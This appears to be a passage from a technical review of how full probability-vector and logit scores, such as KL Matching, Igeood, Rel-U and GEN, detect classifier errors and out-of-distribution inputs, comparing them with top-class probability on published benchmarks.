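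The divergence equals −Σ pⱼ ln dₖⱼ minus the entropy of p. The first term is large when p puts probability on classes to which the template gives almost none. Because the entropy is subtracted, spread in itself makes a vector less suspicious, the opposite of its effect in the last section's scores. A flat vector still scores very high in a large classifier, because it puts probability on hundreds of classes to which every template gives almost none. With a thousand classes and template entries mostly around one in a million, the uniform vector scores about 6.9.

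Those tiny template entries are hard to estimate. If the husky template's entry for "teapot" were 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the score of the second vector in the table would rise from 0.37 to 0.83, although both entries are negligible as probabilities. With a thousand classes and 50,000 held-out photographs, each template is estimated from about fifty photographs. If the classifier assigns 5% to "teapot" for just one husky photograph, that is enough to bring the entry to 0.001, and without that photograph the entry might be a hundred times smaller. If an entry is exactly zero, any probability on that class makes the divergence infinite. Adding a small constant to every entry prevents this, but the choice of constant affects the scores.

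### Results on ImageNet and Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the scores on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. Three of their six OOD collections were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (in which every pixel takes one of two extreme values) and computer-generated blobs. The other three were real photographs of textures and of scenes. These are the AUROCs:

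| OOD inputs | Top-class probability | Maximum logit | KL Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| Blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 |
| Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Published mean | 85.2 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

(The six values for top-class probability average 83.8, not 85.2.)

KL Matching has the highest mean, but only because of the blobs. Without them, the maximum logit averages 89.0 and KL Matching 86.8. On the three collections of real photographs, the maximum logit averages 82.3, KL Matching 81.0 and top-class probability 78.0. An engineer is much more likely to encounter an unfamiliar object or scene than a blob, so KL Matching's relevant advantage is the three points over top-class probability.

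Other measures on the same real photographs give a more complicated picture:

| Average over the three real collections | Top-class probability | Maximum logit | KL Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 24.3 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| FPR95, OOD inputs positive (lower is better) | 66.0 | 59.3 | 63.7 |

KL Matching clearly leads in the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends heavily on whether the inputs with the most suspicious scores are really OOD. But it raises more false alarms than the maximum logit when catching 95% of the OOD photographs. Both results make sense if some OOD photographs produce vectors unlike any template, which are easy to detect with few false alarms, while others produce typical vectors, which are very hard to detect.

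KL Matching's precision-recall advantage did not carry over to a second classifier, which recognises 365 kinds of scene from the Places365 collection. There, the maximum logit and KL Matching both had a mean AUROC of 85.8, compared with 76.0 for top-class probability. They were almost equal on the two real OOD collections, with 79 each on textures, and 64 and 65 on scenes from 69 other categories. KL Matching had the higher mean area under the precision-recall curve, 30.5 against 19.2, but only because it scored 88 on Rademacher noise, where the maximum logit scored 16. On textures the figures were 12 and 11, and on the other scenes both were 6.

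Hendrycks and colleagues chose the maximum logit for the rest of their experiments. They argue that the two methods performed similarly and that KL Matching is less convenient because it needs held-out data. Given their AUROCs, the choice was sensible. KL Matching, now the best-known score that uses class templates, was described in an appendix as a check on the intuition behind the simpler maximum logit score.

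### The MOS comparison

Two years later, Huang and Li included KL Matching as a competitor to their own method. They used a different ImageNet classifier, a 101-layer network from the BiT family, and only real OOD images: plants from iNaturalist, natural scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. Each cell gives the AUROC, then FPR95 with familiar images as the positive cases:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
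|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 87.6 / 63.7 | 78.3 / 80.0 | 76.8 / 81.4 | 74.5 / 82.7 | 79.3 / 77.0 |
| Energy | 88.5 / 64.9 | 85.3 / 65.3 | 81.4 / 73.0 | 75.8 / 80.9 | 82.7 / 71.0 |
| KL Matching | 93.0 / 27.4 | 78.7 / 67.5 | 76.5 / 72.6 | 87.1 / 49.7 | 83.8 / 54.3 |
| MOS | 98.2 / 9.3 | 92.0 / 40.6 | 89.1 / 49.5 | 81.2 / 60.4 | 90.1 / 40.0 |

MOS requires a specially trained classifier. Huang and Li sorted the thousand classes into eight groups, such as animals and plants, and added a class called "others" to each group. They then retrained the last layer to classify a photograph of a dog, for example, as "others" in every group except animals. An input is suspicious if its probability of "others" is high in all eight groups. MOS worked best on average, although KL Matching beat it on textures.

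KL Matching had the best averages among the scores that work with an ordinary classifier, and this time no synthetic inputs contributed to its lead. But its AUROC gain over top-class probability came from the plants and textures. On the two scene collections, its AUROC was almost the same as that of top-class probability and well below that of the energy score.

The gain in FPR95 was much larger than the gain in AUROC, and it appeared on all four collections. When Huang and Li allowed 5% of familiar images to be wrongly flagged as OOD, KL Matching detected 46% of the OOD images on average, and top-class probability detected 23%. Even on Places, where the AUROCs were equal, KL Matching detected 27% and top-class probability 19%. Top-class probability must therefore have done better there at looser thresholds.

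This agrees with the ImageNet results of Hendrycks and colleagues, although their FPR95 seemed to contradict it. They counted OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 measures the false alarms needed to catch nearly every OOD input. Huang and Li's measures how many OOD inputs are missed when few false alarms are allowed. KL Matching does well when only a few false alarms are acceptable and poorly when almost every OOD input must be caught. Neither team tested it on error detection, for which it looks ill-suited because it can rank a confident prediction as more unusual than a less confident one.

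### What a thousand templates cost

Huang and Li also timed the methods on 60,000 images. Top-class probability took 3.1 minutes, including running the network, and KL Matching took 20.6 minutes, about 17 milliseconds more per image. Huang and Li explain that KL Matching's running time grows linearly with the number of classes because it compares every input with every template. Each comparison also sums one term per class, so the number of terms per image grows with the square of the number of classes and reaches a million for ImageNet.

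Most of the slowdown that Huang and Li measured probably comes from how the comparison was programmed, though, because a graphics card should not need 17 milliseconds to compute a million terms. The entropy of the new vector is the same for every template, and the logarithms of the templates can be computed in advance. The remaining step is to multiply a thousand-by-thousand table by the vector, which takes a million multiplications, while a network of this size needs billions for each image. In *Igeood*, computing the distances to 100 class centres took only 0.17 milliseconds per image, compared with 19 for running the network.

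Storage becomes an obstacle with far more classes. At four bytes per entry, the templates take up 4 megabytes for a thousand classes, but would take up 40 gigabytes for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It would be hard to collect enough held-out predictions for every template even with far fewer classes than that.

### Igeood's distance on a sphere

*Igeood* replaces the KL divergence with the Fisher-Rao distance. The entries of a probability vector sum to 1, so doubling their square roots gives a point on a sphere of radius 2. The Fisher-Rao distance between two probability vectors is the length of the shortest path along the sphere's surface between their points. It ranges from 0 when the vectors are identical to π when no class has a positive probability in both.

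This upper limit makes the distance much less sensitive to tiny entries. In the husky example, lowering the template's entry for "teapot" from 0.001 to 0.00001 more than doubled the KL divergence of the vector with 10% on "teapot". The same change raises the vector's Fisher-Rao distance only from 0.60 to 0.65.

*Igeood* also computes its class centres differently from KL Matching. It groups training images by their true class, so it needs labels. Each centre is the point with the smallest average distance to the vectors in its group, which gradient descent finds in a few seconds. This point is more like a median than a mean, so a few stray vectors should move it less than they would move a KL Matching template.

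A new vector's score is the sum of its distances to all the centres, and a low sum suggests that the input is unfamiliar. A confident vector is close to one centre and almost π away from each of the others, so with ten classes its sum is about 9π, or 28.3. The uniform vector is moderately far from every centre, and its sum is lower, at about 25.0. The detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

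Summing the distances to all the class centres measures something different from taking the smallest distance. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly gives them probability vectors near the corners of the simplex, so the centres are near the corners too. If the centres were exactly at the corners, the smallest distance would rank inputs the same way as the top-class probability. The sum would be Σ 2 arccos √pⱼ, which stays the same when probabilities are swapped between classes. It would therefore measure how spread out the probabilities are, without using any information about which classes usually go together.

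If the centres were exactly at the corners, the sum of the distances would be an odd measure of spread, because 2 arccos √p and 2 arccos √(1 − p) always add up to π. Any vector with all its probability on two classes would have the same sum as a fully confident one, even if it were split 50–50. In the earlier eleven-class example, the sum would be 31.4, the maximum, for the photograph with a single rival at 0.10, and 30.1 for the one with ten rivals at 0.01. A close contest between two classes often leads to an error, but it would not lower the sum, which would fall only when probability spreads over three or more classes. This describes the score only roughly, because the actual centres are not exactly at the corners, particularly after the temperature scaling that *Igeood* applies first.

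The paper compares the sum with the minimum for both Fisher-Rao distance and KL divergence. The networks were a DenseNet and a ResNet, two convolutional designs. The table gives the percentage of OOD images rejected when 95% of familiar images are accepted, averaged over eight OOD collections:

| Network and training data | Fisher-Rao, sum | Fisher-Rao, minimum | KL, sum | KL, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
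| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 65.6 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 72.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 62.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 45.6 |
| ResNet, house numbers | 78.3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 66.3 |

When the distances are summed, the two columns always differ by less than a point, so the choice of distance hardly matters. The minimum KL divergence, the version most like KL Matching, was the worst option in four of the five rows. The paper suggests that the sum helps because it uses extra information from the other classes. If the centres are near the corners, most of that information is about spread, and these results provide little support for class templates.

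The gains over simpler scores were small. Averaged over six combinations of network and training data, the results were:

| Score | OOD images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 44.9% | 84.8 |
| Top-class probability, tuned temperature | 50.3% | 84.8 |
| Energy, tuned temperature | 51.1% | 85.2 |
| *Igeood*, tuned temperature | 51.6% | 85.7 |

Most of the improvement in the share of OOD images rejected came from the temperature, which can be applied just as well to the top-class probability. The paper also chose the temperatures using real OOD images from iSUN, a collection of scenes, and an engineer may have nothing comparable. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the paper repeats the tuning with nine OOD collections. On average, *Igeood* then rejected 68.0% of the OOD images and the energy score rejected 67.9%. The paper's larger improvements come from versions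 that also use the network's internal features.

### Distance from the average correct prediction

Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, use Euclidean distance to detect errors. The centre for each class is the average vector of the training images that the classifier correctly assigned to it. Each class also has a safety threshold, the smallest distance between its centre and any incorrect training prediction. Their method accepts a prediction if its vector is closer to the centre than this threshold and otherwise passes it to a person. They expect the accepted predictions to be 100% accurate.

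For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, the thresholds for all ten classes were between 0.69 and 0.72. Only 4 of the 9,838 correctly classified test digits were at or beyond them, while almost all the misclassified digits were beyond them. The thresholds therefore appear to separate correct from incorrect predictions almost perfectly.

Some of the incorrect predictions had distances of 1.40. With ten classes, no vector can be more than 0.95 from the corner of its *predicted* class, and the centres were close to the corners, so these must be distances to the centre of the *true* class. Any vector less than 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 from the corner for class k has its largest entry at k, so if k is the true class, the prediction is correct. The geometry of the simplex alone therefore explains why the thresholds were near 0.707 and almost no errors lay inside them. The rule can't be applied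 this way in practice, because the true class of a new input is unknown.

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, measure the distance to the centre of the predicted class, which is always available, and reject predictions beyond a threshold that they vary from 0.8 down to 0.05. On the MNIST training images, the number of correct predictions for each wrong one rose from 64 at a threshold of 0.8 to 632 at 0.05, while the share of images rejected rose from almost none to 8.2%. These figures imply that the tightest threshold removed about nine tenths of the errors, and that about one in six rejected digits had been misclassified. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 197 to 536 with only 1.2% of images rejected.

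They also gave the digit classifier handwritten letters, and CIFAR-10 photographs converted to the format of MNIST. These are the percentages rejected:

| Distance threshold | MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 32.8 | 72.8 |
| 0.05 | 8.2 | 61.3 | 97.0 |

A threshold of 0.7, close to the values the 2024 rule produced, accepts more than 97% of the letters as digits. The tightest threshold works well for photographs but still accepts almost 40% of the letters.

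Sikar and colleagues did not compare their distance with the top-class probability, and the two are nearly interchangeable here. If p₁ is the top-class probability, the distance to the corner of the predicted class ranges from about 1.05 (1 − p₁), when the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, to √2 (1 − p₁), when one other class has all of it. If the centres were exactly at the corners, a threshold of 0.05 would accept every prediction with a top-class probability above 0.965 and reject every one below 0.952. The rest of the vector could affect the decision only between these two values. The real centres lie slightly inside the corners, so these limits are approximate, but a threshold on the top-class probability should give much the same results without any centres.

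Like the top-class probability, the distance can also fail to flag an input that belongs to none of the classes. One handwritten "z" was only 0.009 from the centre for the digit 2. That is less than half the median distance for correctly classified training images of a 2, which was 0.021 in the 2024 experiments with a network of the same design.

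## Scores that learn which vectors accompany errors

Templates and densities can show that a vector is unusual, but errors often come with ordinary vectors, as when a dog mistaken for a cat gets the usual vector for "cat". With labelled held-out data, a score can instead compare each new vector with the vectors of known mistakes. By Bayes' rule,

P(wrong | p) = P(wrong) × f(p | wrong) / f(p)

where f(p) is how often the vector p occurs among all predictions and f(p | wrong) is how often it occurs among wrong ones. Templates and densities describe only f(p). A rare vector has a low f(p), but it is suspicious only if it is more common among the mistakes. As shown earlier, ranking predictions by their true chance of error gives the highest AUROC, and *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) points out that measuring this AUROC takes only a record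 of right and wrong predictions. The methods in this section try to learn that ranking from examples.

### How Rel-U weights pairs of classes

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, propose a score called Rel-U. It uses a matrix with one entry, dᵢⱼ, for each pair of classes:

score(p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Rel-U's score is the average entry of a matrix d over pairs of labels drawn at random from the probability vector. The entry for two classes should be large if probability tends to be split between them when the classifier is wrong. If every entry for two different classes is 1, the score is Gini impurity, which DOCTOR uses. Rel-U extends DOCTOR by giving some pairs more weight than others.

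The entries come from held-out predictions, and the best matrix is the one that minimises

(1 − λ) × (average score of right predictions) − λ × (average score of wrong predictions)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the wrong predictions count. The matrix must be symmetric, with no negative entries and with zeros on its diagonal, so that a vector with all its probability on one class scores 0. The sum of the squared entries also has a fixed limit, because otherwise one could improve the objective forever by scaling the matrix up.

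The objective is linear in each entry, so the solution needs no iterative training. Let wᵢⱼ be the average of pᵢpⱼ over the wrong held-out predictions, and rᵢⱼ its average over the right ones. Up to a common scaling factor, the best entry for two different classes is

dᵢⱼ = max(0, λwᵢⱼ − (1 − λ)rᵢⱼ)

If every entry comes out as 0, the method falls back on Gini impurity.

Suppose that a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks makes these predictions on 1,000 held-out photographs:

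| Vector (cat, dog, truck) | Photographs | Wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05, 0) | 200 | 100 | 0.20 |
| (0.60, 0, 0.40) | 10 | 2 | 0.67 |
| all probability on one class | 790 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is badly overconfident when it chooses between cats and dogs. The product of the cat and dog probabilities averages 0.0466 over the 102 wrong predictions and 0.0053 over the 898 right ones. With λ = 0.5, the cat–dog entry is half the difference, 0.0206. The same calculation gives 0.0013 for the cat–truck entry. The cat–dog product is 0.0475 for the first vector, which therefore scores 2 × 0.0206 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.0020. The second vector scores 2 × 0.0013 × 0.24 ≈ 0.0006. Rel-U correctly ranks the first vector as more uncertain, with a score about three times as high, while entropy and the top-class probability both rank the second as more uncertain.

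Dadalto and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in a real matrix. On CIFAR-10, when the classifier got a dog wrong, it usually predicted a cat, and vice versa. The matrix had a high entry for that pair.

However, an entry also grows with the number of photographs in which the two classes compete, even if the classifier's probabilities for them are accurate. Suppose the classifier outputs (0.60, 0.40, 0) for 200 photographs and gets 80 wrong, and outputs (0.60, 0, 0.40) for 10 photographs and gets 4 wrong. Both vectors have an error rate of 40%, as their probabilities imply, but the cat–dog entry is 20 times as large as the cat–truck entry. A new photograph with the vector (0.95, 0.05, 0) would then score about four times as high as one with (0.60, 0, 0.40), even though its prediction has only a 5% chance of being wrong if its probabilities are accurate. So Rel-U can make the ranking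 worse for a well-calibrated classifier, because it does not distinguish common confusions from those where the classifier is overconfident.

Rel-U is also limited because its matrix is symmetric. It gives "cat" at 0.7 with "dog" at 0.3 the same score as the reverse, so it can't learn that the classifier mistakes dogs for cats more often than cats for dogs. With only two classes, the matrix has a single free entry, which multiplies every score by the same number, so Rel-U ranks predictions exactly as the top-class probability does.

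### Results on ordinary and corrupted images

The main tests used two convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34. Dadalto and colleagues trained each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in five different ways, which gave 20 classifiers. They divided each test set into one part for fitting the scores and another for evaluating them, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the right ones. The first four rows are for ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss:

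| Classifier | Top-class probability | ODIN | DOCTOR | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |
| Mean of all 20 classifiers | 46.5 | 39.9 | 36.1 | 35.1 |

Rel-U was the best score for 11 of the 20 classifiers and tied with DOCTOR for another three. But its average advantage over DOCTOR, which treats all pairs alike, was only one point. Its much larger advantage over the plain top-class probability overstates what the matrix adds, because Rel-U, DOCTOR and ODIN all had a tuned temperature and could alter the image slightly. ODIN, which is the top-class probability with those two adjustments, closed more than half of the gap. The methods had similar AUROCs.

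The results on shifted data are more encouraging. Dadalto and colleagues took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at the highest of five intensities. They fitted the matrix using only clean images. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the 19 corruptions:

| Network | DOCTOR | Rel-U, 10% of test set for fitting | Rel-U, 50% for fitting |
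|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 78.5 |

Rel-U did best on blurred and foggy images. For ResNet-34 with 10% of the test set used for fitting, the AUROC rose from 73 to 81 on fog and from 75 to 82 on defocus blur, but it stayed at 60 on Gaussian noise. This may be because blur makes the classifier's usual confusions more frequent, whereas noise produces new ones that did not appear on the clean images.

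The smaller fitting set contains 1,000 images. ResNet-34 classifies 95.4% of clean images correctly, so this set has only about 46 errors from which to estimate values for 45 pairs of classes. The matrix still helped, but the results were less stable. On images with altered brightness, the share of errors accepted had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across random splits, compared with 1 point when half of the test set was used for fitting.

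### Detectors trained on sorted scores

One can also train a second network to predict whether the classifier is wrong. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) did this in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, using a small network that takes the classifier's logits, sorted from largest to smallest, and outputs a probability of error. They trained it on images the classifier had not seen in training, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its training images.

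Sorting a probability vector removes the information about which class each probability belongs to. The vectors (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.02, 0.28) become identical, so the detector can't learn that a cat–dog split is more likely to be an error than a cat–truck split. In exchange, it can apply what it learns from each error to all predictions with a similar shape, whichever classes they involve. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that sorting worked better in most cases.

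Using only the largest logits also keeps the detector small. It takes 5 for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. Its first layer has 70 units, so it needs 70 weights per logit, or 1,400 for 20 logits and 70,000 for all 1,000. Rel-U has K(K − 1)/2 free entries for K classes, which is 45 for CIFAR-10, 4,950 for CIFAR-100 and 499,500 for ImageNet.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested the detector on six classifiers, three trained on STL-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The mean AUROC for detecting errors was 81.6 for the top-class probability and 82.5 for the detector. They then also gave the detector the classifier's outputs for altered copies of each image, such as mirrored and blurred ones. This raised the mean to 85.7, so about four fifths of the total gain over the top-class probability came from running the classifier several times. For images from classes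 absent from training, the detector without altered copies averaged 71.6, against 71.5 for the top-class probability.

Even the small gain on errors may not come from the shape of the probability vector. Logits include the overall level that softmax removes, and the detector consistently did worse when trained on probabilities instead of logits.

### Confidence functions based on the logits

Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network output layer*, also use logits, but they fit only the threshold for accepting a prediction to labelled data. Their "distribution" is the spread of one input's logits, which they measure with two fixed formulas. The first is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the logits' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The second is the gap between the two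 largest logits, divided by the absolute value of their sum. Neither formula depends on which class each logit belongs to.

Taha and colleagues tested the formulas on 20 models, mostly for extracting relations between words or names from text, with an average accuracy of 84%. With thresholds intended to give 95% accuracy, the gap formula kept 65% of predictions, which were 94% accurate, and kurtosis kept 48%, which were 91% accurate. For a target of 99%, the gap formula kept 41% at 98% accuracy, and kurtosis kept 24% at only 92%. Accepting fewer predictions raised accuracy, but they did not compare either formula with the top-class probability. They said that no existing method estimated confidence for individual predictions, although they cited Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which does so.

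Both formulas also have mathematical problems. Kurtosis is always 1 for two classes, so it can't rank two-class predictions. With more classes, it is the same whether one logit is much higher than the rest or much lower. The logits (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, −5) both have a kurtosis of 2.33, although the first has one clear top class and the second has three classes tied for first. The gap formula gives 0.33 for the logits (2, 1, 0) and 0.04 for (12, 11, 10), even though both produce the same probability vector. The gap formula can also rise far above 1, the maximum that Taha and colleagues claim for it, if the two largest logits have opposite signs.

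*Logit-based Uncertainty Measure in Classification* (2021) fits a mixture of Gaussians for each class to the logit vectors of the training inputs that the classifier got right, and treats a low density as a sign of uncertainty. The density measures how unusual a logit vector is compared with those of correct predictions. Because the fit leaves out the mistakes, it doesn't show whether a rare vector is common among errors or equally rare there.

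### Recalibration under another name

One objection is that a score trained to recognise errors is just a recalibrated confidence. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's detector estimates the probability that a prediction is wrong, so one minus its output estimates the probability that it is right. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* turns calibration into the same question, "Is the prediction correct?" The inputs can also overlap, since *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) sorts the logits before recalibrating them, much as the detector does. If the classifier were fully calibrated, no such score could outperform its top-class probability.

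Recalibrating only the top-class probability can't take pairs of classes into account. Any function of that probability must give the same value to a 0.70 prediction of "cat" whether the rival is "dog" or "truck", whereas Rel-U can tell the two apart. In principle, recalibrating the whole vector can also make this distinction. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) proposes Dirichlet calibration, which multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a full matrix and can therefore learn that a cat–dog split needs a different correction from a cat–truck split.

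Rabanser and Papernot explain the connection through *multicalibration*, which requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of inputs as well as overall. A second model that predicts the classifier's mistakes can test for miscalibration. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, that confidence must be wrong for some groups. If no second model can do this, the classifier is effectively multicalibrated.

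Dadalto and colleagues ran a direct check by applying temperature scaling before computing the scores. For this test, they did not alter the images and set λ to 0.5. The table again gives the percentage of wrong predictions accepted along with 95% of the right ones:

| Classifier | DOCTOR, before → after | Rel-U, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 31.1 → 28.2 | 32.7 → 27.7 |
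| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 44.4 → 45.9 | 45.7 → 46.6 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 24.3 → 23.0 | 26.2 → 24.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 40.0 → 38.7 | 40.6 → 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0 → 55.4 | 51.7 → 53.0 |

On ImageNet, Rel-U led DOCTOR by 24 points before temperature scaling and by about 2 afterwards. The ImageNet classifier was very badly calibrated, with an ECE of 41%, and fitting one temperature gave DOCTOR about 85% of the benefit that Rel-U had obtained from its matrix. On the CIFAR sets, DOCTOR was slightly better in seven of the eight comparisons. Dadalto and colleagues conclude that Rel-U is robust to calibration, which fairly describes its steady ImageNet result. But most of what the matrix learned on ImageNet seems to have been a correction that a single temperature could have made.

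*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) reports a similar tie for a different score, which measures reliability from the geometry of calibrated vectors. The score's AUROC for detecting errors was 80.1, and the top-class probability and entropy each reached about 80 on the same vectors.

### When there are few errors to learn from

An accurate classifier makes few errors from which a detector can learn. At 99% accuracy, it misclassifies only about ten of 1,000 held-out images. Bahat and Shakhnarovich gave errors more weight in training and used dropout, which randomly switches off units to reduce overfitting. Reweighting stops the detector from ignoring the errors, but the detector still can't learn error patterns that don't appear in those few examples.

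A flexible detector can do worse than the plain top-class probability. Dadalto and colleagues used the held-out data to train a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on the classifier's internal features. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, it accepted 78.4% of the errors, compared with 45.1% for the top-class probability, and it was also worse for the other three classifiers they tried. Overfitting is the likely cause, since the internal features should contain at least as much information as the probabilities.

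Rel-U is more stable because each of its entries is a difference between two averages. It can still fail for pairs of classes that are rare among the errors. If two classes often share the probability in correct predictions but happen not to in the few wrong ones, their entry becomes 0. A new prediction split equally between those two classes then scores 0, the same as a completely certain prediction. Adding a small constant to every entry would prevent this by mixing some Gini impurity into the score.

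Recalibrating the whole vector is limited by the same shortage of data. In tests of Dirichlet calibration, a version with an ordinary penalty on large weights changed so many predictions that it raised the error rate of three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, in one case from 26.1% to 31.0%. A version that penalised the weights linking different classes raised that network's error rate only to 26.2% and lowered the error rate of the other three. Rabanser and Papernot also cite evidence that Dirichlet calibration consistently lowers the AUROC for errors.

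Weaker classifiers make more mistakes, so a detector has more of them to learn from. *ViLU* (2025) trains a failure predictor for vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. The predictor's advantage over other uncertainty measures was largest on datasets where the model's accuracy was low. The extra errors may partly explain this, but the competing measures also became less reliable on those datasets.

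## Full-vector scores compared with calibrated top-class confidence

Many of the tests described so far compared full-vector scores with a weak baseline, a top-class probability that had not been recalibrated. A stricter test would first scale the top-class probability with a suitable temperature, compute all the scores on the same trained networks, and report results for wrong predictions and OOD inputs separately. Recent comparisons come closer to this standard, but none meets it fully. In the largest, GEN and the top-class probability do best on wrong predictions, while scores that use logits or internal features do best on most OOD inputs.

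### Twenty-two scores on 320 networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and a version of CIFAR-100 that merges its hundred classes into 20. They used 280 VGG-13 networks, a convolutional design, which had learned from scratch by one of three methods:

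- *ConfidNet* uses ordinary cross-entropy training, after which a small extra network learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.
- The method of DeVries and Taylor makes the network output a confidence value as well. When that value is low, the right answer is partly mixed into the prediction, but the network pays a penalty.
- *Deep Gamblers* adds an extra class that means "abstain".

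The other 40 networks were vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned.

Eleven of the scores use the network's internal features. The rest include the top-class probability, the maximum logit, the energy score, the confidence learned by each training method, and five entropies. Two of these, Shannon entropy and GEN, appeared in earlier sections. The other three, with the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, are:

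- *collision entropy*: −ln Σ pⱼ²
- *Rényi entropy*: ln(Σ pⱼ^α) / (1 − α), summed over the M largest entries, with α between 0 and 1
- *guessing entropy*: Σ j pⱼ, the average number of guesses needed to find the true class when one guesses the likeliest class first

For the two eleven-class photographs with a top-class probability of 0.90, these scores are:

| Score | One rival with 0.10 | Ten rivals with 0.01 |
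|---|---|---|
| Collision entropy | 0.198 | 0.209 |
| Rényi entropy, α = 0.5, all classes | 0.47 | 1.33 |
| Guessing entropy | 1.10 | 1.55 |

Collision entropy depends only on Σ pⱼ², so it ranks inputs exactly as DOCTOR does. Guessing entropy is very sensitive to long tails because it multiplies each probability by its rank. If a classifier with 200 classes gives one class 0.90 and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the others, the guessing entropy is 11.0, compared with 1.1 when one other class has all of the remaining 0.10.

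All five entropies are permutation-invariant, so they do not depend on which class receives which probability. The comparison includes no score that uses class templates or weights pairs of classes, so it does not test KL Matching or Rel-U.

### How they tested the rankings

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used two measures. One is the AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all levels of acceptance. The other is the AUGRC, which averages the share of *all* inputs that are both accepted and failures. If a fraction f of the inputs are failures, the AUGRC works out as

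f(1 − f)(1 − AUROC) + f²/2

where the AUROC counts failures as the positive cases. On one network and one test set, the AUGRC therefore ranks scores exactly as AUROC does.

The statistical procedure first ranks the scores from best to worst within each block, which is one combination of OOD collection, training method, training dataset and measure. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow. If they do, Conover's test compares every pair of scores at the 5% level. The procedure then identifies a top group that includes the winner and has no significant differences between its scores.

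Scores in the same top group may still differ, since there may be too little data to separate them. A score outside the group may not actually be worse, because the main analysis compares 231 pairs of scores without correcting for multiple comparisons. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied a correction, every reported group kept its members, but new scores could join. The blocks also count the same networks under both AURC and AUGRC, which are closely related measures, so differences may look more certain than they are.

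### GEN and top-class probability lead on errors

The scores that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier name as leaders are:

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | GEN, top-class probability, learned confidence | GEN, top-class probability |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
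| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

The result gives no clear reason to replace the top-class probability with GEN for error detection. It is more informative than a comparison with the raw top-class probability because the baseline's temperature was tuned. The tuning used held-out familiar images and minimised the AUGRC instead of the log loss, so it selected the temperature that ranked errors best, which may not be the one that made the probabilities accurate. For error detection, this should make the baseline at least as hard to beat as an ordinary calibrated one.

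As shown earlier, temperature scaling also lets the smaller probabilities affect how the top-class probability ranks inputs. The tuned baseline can therefore capture some of the information that entropy was meant to add.

GEN's place among the top-performing scores does not show that small probabilities help to detect errors. As its exponent g approaches 1, GEN over all classes approaches Gini impurity, Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which ranks confident predictions in nearly the same order as the top-class probability does. A version of GEN tuned to detect errors could therefore do well by behaving almost like the top-class probability.

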